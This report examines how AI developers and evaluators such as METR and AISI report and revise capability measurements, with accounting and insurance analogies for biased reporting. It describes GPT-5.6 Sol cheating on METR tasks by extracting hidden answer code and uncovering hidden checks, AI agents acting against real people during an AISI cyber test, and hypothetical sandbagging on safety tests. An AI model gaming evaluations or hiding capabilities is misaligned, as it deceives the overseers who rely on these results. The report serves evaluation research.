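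Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one biological exercise, graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model. That is almost 80% more than the 8.4 days estimated for Opus 5.5, released less than seven weeks earlier. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold, but complained that nobody could tell how high a number would have put it above. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint the year before.

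OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, addresses part of the problem by separating the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore tell whether a surprising score should affect the verdict. OpenAI also puts a change log at the front, as Anthropic does.

Google has expanded its reporting the most. In October 2026, it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside a short model card. The report has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and deliberate underperformance. It is 217 pages long, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, whereas Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was seven pages. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

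Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the Argon report but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of switching between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. For example, if Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 80% on a test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70% and Argon scored 75%, Google could truthfully report a 5-point improvement by mentioning only Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google could have avoided the suspicion by giving both older models' scores on every measure.

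## How do independent evaluators revise their published measurements?

Outside evaluators also make mistakes and have to replace tests that have become too easy for newer models. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, has revised its best-known measurement several times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has cut its estimate of the doubling time of cyber capabilities from 8 months to 4.7 months. Readers need to know how much of each change came from new models and how much from new methods.

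### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks and estimates the time for the rest. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

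The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. If p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter, and the model would reach 80% only on 15-minute tasks.

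Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the measurement's main authors complained that many readers overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### New tasks and remeasured models

METR's original series showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But only 14 of its 170 tasks took a human eight hours or more, which made strong models hard to measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

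In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The new set had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and the upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long humans would take on the rest.

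METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed a very different scaffold, or had been too weak at release to affect the trend. The horizons below are in minutes.

| Model | Original series | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
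| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means about 26% faster growth.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It acknowledged that this meant estimating a slightly different quantity, but considered the better set of tasks worth the change. An accountant would call this a change of policy and expect restated figures for earlier years. METR restated earlier figures where it could and kept the original series on its website beside the new one. It disclosed that its trend since 2019 combines the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones.

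METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which AISI developed. The move could have changed scores even on identical tasks, so METR tested five models on the old tasks in both systems and three on the new tasks in both. For o3, it published the results, measured in minutes, for all four combinations of tasks and software.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
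|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon under both the old and new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. For Opus 4.5, the new software reduced the horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. The published increase of 31 minutes therefore combines a fall of 19 and a rise of 50, though random variation between runs could account for part of either change. METR concluded that the software had a relatively small effect overall, with statistically significant differences for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3.

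METR's January post gives two doubling times: seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The new method reduced the second figure from 109 days in the original series. Because the two figures cover different periods, someone who remembers the seven months from 2025 and compares it with the 89 days might wrongly conclude that METR had more than halved its estimate.

### Correcting a mistake in the curve

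On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve. Its formula had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so METR has few failures from which to estimate where the model's success rate drops to 50%. A curve that is too flat reaches that point too late, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the horizon too short. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR explained in a longer post on 20 March.

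METR didn't need to test any model again, because it could fit the corrected curve to the saved results. The longer post compares the old and corrected horizons for every model. The 3 March entry in the log on METR's website mentions the mistake but not the size of its effect.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours after the correction. Its published horizon had earlier risen from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, so it ended close to where it started, without any change in the model. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, which took it from 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 to 2.4 times. A reader who doesn't know about the correction and takes each figure from the original announcement can't compare the two models fairly.

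#### Other reasonable choices

At the same time, METR tried other ways of analysing the same results, most of which lowered the time horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out public tasks, mainly because the model had done very well on five public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

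More surprisingly, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve flatter. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply for long tasks.

Nearly all these alternatives stayed within the published interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Because of intervals like this, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurement can't distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. This is partly right, but METR calculates each model's interval separately, and a paired comparison of two models would probably be more precise.

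Outsiders can check METR's analysis because it publishes its code and data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors depended on task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

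Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress may come from models passing through this range.

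### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden checks. METR published three estimates.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
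|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If it had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3 hours, readers would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Opus 4.6. That comparison might have been unfair, because the usual method penalises a model that cheats often more than one that cheats rarely, even if both could solve the same tasks without cheating.

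The figures are also more useful together. If the model had followed the rules, it would have succeeded in some of the attempts where it cheated and failed in others. The estimated horizon is therefore probably too short if all of these attempts count as failures, and too long if they all count as successes. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

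Publishing three figures was better than publishing one. The 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates, so on its own it would not have shown readers how much the result depended on the scoring rule. Publishing all three does let people choose whichever suits them, and a company could advertise 270 hours to customers while citing 11.3 to regulators. In the press, however, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained what each figure meant and which rule METR normally uses.

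METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Using this other evidence was sensible, but relying on the trend would make it harder to notice a model that broke from it.

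### Past the 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The data file lists Mythos Preview at about 17.4 hours, but METR reported "at least 16 hours", according to Metavert. Only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

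By giving a lower bound, METR avoided claiming more precision than its tasks could support, but a much stronger successor would also get "at least 16 hours". METR had warned readers about this limit before it stopped relying on the test. In its progress report for February 2026, it described the expanded task set as "now nearly saturated", only weeks after releasing it.

METR says on its website that it publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. This policy is reasonable for a small organisation, but if the strongest models are also the hardest to measure, they will tend to be missing from the chart, and readers might mistake their absence for a pause in progress.

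METR published its next big update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' ability to help with AI research, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

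Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but scoring them depends on people's judgment. If METR's staff become stricter or more lenient, scores will change even if the models don't. METR could check for this by having staff rescore some old answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### AISI's estimate of cyber progress

AISI applies the same method to hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It mainly reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK government repeated that figure when it announced AISI's first report on AI trends. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the old rate and almost sixfold at the new one.

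AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports both estimates and adds that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded both trends. AISI was unsure whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI does more than most evaluators to keep scores comparable across models. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It also checked whether any one model was responsible for the February result by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

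But AISI doesn't explain how much of the fall in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 came from new models and how much from a different calculation. The starting date alone could make a large difference. A study by the research firm Lyptus, reported by The Decoder, found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. If AISI's November estimate covered a longer period than its February one, part of the apparent acceleration would come from the choice of dates. AISI could separate the two effects without retesting any models by applying the February calculation to only the models it had in November.

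METR's results on software tasks give some outside support for the faster rate. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks, so a few badly chosen hacking tasks are unlikely to explain the agreement. Both assume that tasks which take humans longer are harder for AI, so an error in that assumption could affect both results.

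AISI's tasks are also too short to measure the limit of what Mythos Preview can do. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI also found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested earlier and solved a simulated network that no model had solved before. Both versions had the same name, so readers knew the model had changed only because AISI said so.

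#### Comparing models on one network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results are easier to interpret than a new doubling time would be, because all three models attacked the same network. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

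Results are harder to compare with those from AISI's earlier tests. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its riskiest tests and then, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reassessed how it designs its tests. The changes were necessary, but a model with less internet access may score lower than it would have in the spring. Rerunning an older model under the new conditions would measure the effect.

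Zero Energy itself may also change. AISI intended the models to break into the network's outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the router let them skip that step. If AISI fixes the mistake, the next model will face a harder test than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

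## Which incentives distort what is reported?

AI developers have reasons to understate the danger of their models and, in some situations, to overstate it. A developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the verdict, yet it may have to delay a product or pay for new safeguards if a model turns out to be more capable than expected. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI lose little in that case. Evidence that these incentives change what developers publish is mostly indirect. Accounting and insurance researchers have measured similar pressures more directly because they can compare thousands of company results.

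### The cost of crossing a threshold

Suppose a developer needs four months to build safeguards for a model past its danger threshold, and each month's delay costs $50 million. Judging the model to be below the threshold saves the developer $200 million, but if that judgment is wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. If wrongly clearing a model is ten times as bad as delaying it needlessly, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is past the threshold exceeds 9%. But if the developer bears only a fifth of the harm from wrongly clearing it, that mistake is only twice as bad for the developer as a needless delay, and its own interest is to wait until the probability exceeds 33%.

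A developer can get a convenient verdict without falsifying anything. Suppose its threshold is a score of 60%, and the evaluators' best score rises from 52% in the first week to 57% in the second and 61% in the third as they improve the scaffold. If they stop after two weeks, the developer can truthfully report 57%. It can also interpret a borderline score leniently or reword the threshold. Weak elicitation, such as stopping early, is the hardest of these to notice, because readers can't see what further attempts would have scored.

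Anthropic dropped its threshold for entry-level research when it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. After its staff survey, it followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. It had plausible reasons for both decisions, and outsiders can't know whether it would have done the same if the results had pointed the other way. Developers have also published verdicts against their commercial interest. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under its existing framework, although it had already announced that it would rewrite that framework.

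*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy against weak elicitation. OpenAI tries to approximate everything a determined attacker could get from the model. It uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it watches for better techniques afterwards. This is a good standard, but OpenAI still decides how long to spend on elicitation. A developer could publish its best score after each week of elicitation, so that readers could see whether the score was still rising when the evaluators stopped.

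### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its newest models. GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless". All three articles rely on the same anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another.

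Less than a year later, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He wrote that it was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days, which he considered too little time.

Developers with a short deadline tend to rely on evidence they can collect quickly. Automated tests may take hours and a staff survey a few days, but the laboratory trials most useful near a threshold can take months. Lack of time also tends to make a model look less capable, because when evaluators keep their best result, more testing can raise the score but not lower it.

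Time pressure can also lead developers to rely on the model they are testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help debug the software used to evaluate it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, criticised the practice but credited Anthropic with disclosing it.

A shorter testing period can include as much testing as a longer one, because developers can automate work that once took weeks and test early versions while training continues. Outside evaluators benefit less from these changes if they get access only just before release. A developer could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many hours its staff and outside evaluators spent on each kind of test.

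### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can also make a model look less dangerous by reporting only how it behaves with its safeguards on. If readers know only that the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, they learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. If a developer reports only the model's underlying capability, readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

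*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared chemistry knowledge and compliance with unsafe requests in four models. The knowledge test used about 400 multiple-choice questions, harmless enough that the models almost never refused. For the compliance test, an AI model turned the questions into requests a would-be weapon maker might send, and the researchers kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. Another AI model judged whether the tested models complied.

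| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o refused far less often, a difference that a report on knowledge alone would have hidden. If the report had covered only refusals, o1 would have looked similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, though o1 would probably be much more useful to someone who got past its safeguards.

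In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, Bowen and colleagues used limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 might be safe to offer online if OpenAI kept the model itself from being stolen. They stress that the limits are arbitrary. The test also had only 39 requests. A model that complied with five of them would have a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%, so its true compliance rate might exceed the 20% limit. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so their knowledge scores are lower bounds.

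They also reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. OpenAI had reported o1's results with safeguards and its underlying capabilities. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, even though it let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which could remove the safeguards. Anthropic had reported only underlying capabilities, using a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. Meta had published a single sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and didn't say which version it had tested.

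These gaps don't prove that anyone was hiding bad results. A developer might reasonably think it is enough to show convincingly either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that governments also need results both for the model's capability and for its safeguards, so they can prepare for more capable models and for safeguard failures. Comparing models also requires both results. If last year's model completed 40% of dangerous tasks without safeguards and this year's completes 5% with them, the new model may still be far more capable.

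### Access, lawsuits and criticism

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release. They may worry that publishing a harsh report would lose them access to the next model. This could lead them to soften their reports, but there is little public evidence of how often it does. METR has openly criticised Anthropic's evidence while using material that Anthropic supplied. That example doesn't show how common softening is, because readers never see what evaluators who were refused access would have written.

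Limited access also affects what outsiders can measure. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because developers didn't give them access to any other version. An evaluator might confirm that a model is hard to misuse with safeguards on without being able to check what it can do with them off.

Legal risk can make developers report results vaguely. If a company writes that its model doubled novices' success at a dangerous task, a lawyer could later use the number against it. A claim of "no meaningful uplift" is much harder to disprove. But the law can also penalise companies for leaving out a known risk. Anthropic announced in a stock-market prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. A day earlier, it had published a system card that gave only a verdict on the latest model. The documents' different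 purposes might explain this, but so might greater legal risk in prospectuses.

Companies may also avoid publishing information because they would then have to keep publishing it. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, mostly chief financial officers. One reason the executives gave for withholding information was fear of setting a precedent that would be hard to maintain. An AI developer that publishes a probability for one model would similarly face awkward questions if it left out the probability for the next.

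Critics can strengthen this incentive. Mowshowitz says he criticises Anthropic much more than he would if it ran fewer tests or published less. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher he quotes, warns against simply punishing the most transparent company. If critics treat an admitted weakness as worse than an undisclosed one, developers will learn not to admit weaknesses.

### Reasons to overstate danger

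A Critical rating in cybersecurity is also evidence to customers that a model is exceptionally good with software. A developer could exaggerate the danger to advertise its model, or to persuade governments to restrict its rivals. Accusations of exaggeration are hard to test, because a developer that believed its model was dangerous would say the same things. Independent results help distinguish the two cases. GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network, for example, makes it less likely that OpenAI's rating was only marketing.

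A false alarm also burdens a developer less once it has built the safeguards. Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm when the developer must build new safeguards, and 100 times as bad when it can reuse existing ones. The probability of danger at which the developer should act then falls from 9% to 1%. It may treat a series of models as dangerous as a precaution, including some that it thinks are almost certainly harmless. Before the safeguards are ready, it has an incentive to postpone the first precautionary verdict. A reader could mistake the switch to precautionary verdicts for a sudden jump in the models' abilities.

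### Profits just above zero

Companies that are about to report a small loss have a reason to find a little extra profit, perhaps by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. Without any adjustment, the number of companies should change smoothly from small losses to small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in profit from the year before and unusually many small increases.

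*The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) measured the gap in 161,072 annual results of US companies from 1987 to 2019. It divided each company's profit by its stock-market value, sorted the results into narrow bands, and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many companies each band should contain. In 1997, the band just below zero had 36% fewer companies than expected, and the band just above had 40% more. Before 1995, about half of the expected smallest losses were missing.

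The gap doesn't show what caused it. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, estimated how much of each company's accruals its business couldn't explain. Accruals are the part of profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid. Companies with small profits had unusually high unexplained accruals, but so did companies with small losses. The gap also remained among companies whose unexplained accruals had reduced their profits.

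Dechow and colleagues acknowledged that their measure might miss some manipulation, though it detected companies the SEC had accused of inflating profits. They also proposed innocent explanations. Staff may work harder when a profit is within reach, and stock exchanges used to favour profitable companies.

Researchers also disagree about why the gap shrank in the United States. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that it vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting. But during the dotcom boom, many companies with almost no sales had such high market values that their losses looked tiny relative to those values, which filled in the gap. When Chardonnens and colleagues left out these companies, the gap shrank gradually, with no sharp break in 2002. In Europe, Chardonnens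 and Wallmeier (2024) found that the gap persisted after a similar reform in 2006.

### Insurers' first estimates

Insurance provides a more direct measure of distortion, because insurers must later report how their estimates of unpaid claims turned out. Suppose an insurer should set aside £100 million for unpaid claims, which would leave it with a £1 million loss. If it sets aside only £98 million, it reports a £1 million profit, but the missing £2 million will show up in later revisions.

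*Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings* (Beaver, McNichols and Nelson, 2003) found that insurers with small profits had set aside too little for claims compared with insurers with small losses. The most profitable insurers made the largest adjustments that reduced their profits. Such smoothing lowers reported profits in good years and can leave reserves to draw on in bad ones.

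An honest insurer's errors shouldn't be predictable. In *The Characteristics and Valuation of Loss Reserves of Property Casualty Insurers*, Beaver and McNichols (1998) found that an insurer's revisions to its loss estimates were substantially correlated from one year to the next, so the original estimates hadn't used all the available information. Share prices suggested that investors noticed at least part of the bias and allowed for it.

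The incentive also seems to matter most to companies that have missed a target. Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, compared insurers' financial strength ratings with their target ratings. Insurers below their target chose estimates that raised their profits, but he found no evidence that insurers at or above it did the same.

### Looking for the same pattern in AI reports

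If developers adjust their evaluations to avoid crossing thresholds, unusually many models should score just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Accounting researchers look for a similar pattern in company earnings, but there are far too few models to use their method. Suppose researchers expect 120 out of 5,000 companies to have very small losses and find only 60. The shortfall is about 5.6 standard errors, so chance is an implausible explanation. With 500 companies and the same proportions, they would expect 12 and find 6, a shortfall of only about 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

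AI researchers might have a dozen comparable scores near a threshold. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, they would need to find at least ten of the 12 below the threshold before they could reasonably suspect distortion. Suppose developers did push half of the models that belonged just above the threshold to just below it, so that each score had a 75% chance of being below. The researchers would still find ten or more below only about 39% of the time. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) point out that when an accounting study has little statistical power, finding no significant gap doesn't confirm that there is none.

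There may not be even a dozen comparable scores, because developers use different tests and often judge thresholds qualitatively. They also tend to set thresholds slightly beyond what their current models can do, so many models would fall just below them even if every evaluator were honest. A developer might also limit a model's training to keep it below a threshold, which would produce the same pattern, but the model really would be less dangerous.

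The insurance studies suggest a better approach, which is to retest old models and measure how far their release-day scores fell short. If the shortfalls were consistently larger for models that developers had reported just below a threshold than for models far from one, weak elicitation would be a likely explanation. This would still require many models, but it would use the size of each error instead of only counting verdicts.

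### Volkswagen and Vioxx

Some companies have deliberately manipulated safety tests. In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

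An AI developer could cheat much as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, by training a model to fail well-known tests of dangerous skills. There is no public evidence that a major developer has done so. Outside evaluators could look for it by giving the model unfamiliar tasks that need the same skills, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road.

The case of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is less clear-cut. In 2000, the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial that compared it with an older drug, naproxen. The article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and left out three more. The cut-off date for counting heart problems was about a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better. The researchers said they had followed a cut-off date chosen in advance. The journal's editors responded that at least two of the researchers had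 known about the three heart attacks in time to include them, and that nobody had told the editors about the different dates.

Only four patients taking naproxen had heart attacks, so the published figures already showed a large difference between it and Vioxx. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. An AI developer could likewise publish an alarming score accurately but mislead readers with a convenient explanation for it. Readers can assess such an explanation more easily if the developer says what further evidence would disprove it.

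### Bias without dishonesty

Most distortion probably looks more like the decisions in Graham and colleagues' survey of executives, where 78% said they would sacrifice economic value to make profits look smoother. Most thought this was the right choice because investors punish small disappointments severely. They were much more reluctant to change their accounts, even within the rules. People under pressure can therefore believe they are making a reasonable trade-off.

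Rechecking only the alarming answers, as Anthropic did after its staff survey, can also bias a report. Suppose a developer has 100 test results, of which 50 should be alarming and 50 reassuring. Random mistakes reverse 10% of each kind, so five reassuring results look alarming and five alarming ones look reassuring. The totals are still 50 and 50. The evaluators then recheck all the results that look alarming and correct the five mistakes. They now report 45 alarming results, although the true number is 50.

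Every correction was right and nobody lied, but the report understates the danger. The evaluators may not realise this, because a surprising or worrying result naturally seems to need more checking. To avoid the bias, they should check reassuring results just as carefully. Rechecking a random 20 of the original 50 reassuring results would reveal about two of the hidden mistakes.

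## Who requires or checks consistent reporting?

Evaluators who accidentally bias their own results are unlikely to notice, so readers depend on reporting standards, laws and outside reviewers. For readers comparing two models, the most important requirement is that developers explain what they have changed since their last report. Published standards mostly don't include this requirement. The European Union's rules do, but mainly for updated reports on the same model.

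### A standard for chemical and biological tests

Developers can already follow a detailed standard when they report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a system card should disclose about such tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

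| Group | Example of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability |
| Test construction and grading | The number of items and how graders scored the answers |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the evaluators tested, and with which tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty |
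| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Graders award one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, a card gets half a point if it gives a confidence interval and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues think a card gives outsiders enough information only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. They grade only the reporting, so a card about a badly designed test can get full marks if readers can see from it what is wrong with the test.

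Several of the criteria on interpretation would help a reader who follows one developer from model to model. The developer should say what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before testing. If last year's card said a score of 60% would have changed the conclusion, and this year's model scores 70% with the same conclusion, readers can ask why it didn't change. The developer should also predict how much the model will improve with better tools over the next three to six months, and when a model in the same family might reach a threshold. Readers could then check these predictions against the next card.

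Developers should also describe notable disagreements. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, three of eight team members dispute the verdict, and one of them thinks the developer has underestimated how quickly better tools will improve the model. Readers of the next model card could check whether that person was right.

But no criterion requires the developer to return to any of this in its next card. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately apply the standard to one document at a time, and information published elsewhere doesn't count. This saves readers from hunting for details, but a developer could also replace every test between two models and get full marks for both cards without mentioning the change.

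Some existing criteria come close to covering consistent reporting from one model to the next. Under them, developers should disclose any changes they make to a public test and report results under alternative conditions, such as different tools. Running one model with both last year's and this year's tools would arguably meet the second criterion. A new criterion would only need to require a list of changes since the previous card, the reasons for them, and a bridging run of this kind.

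### How three system cards did

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and only eight were met fully.

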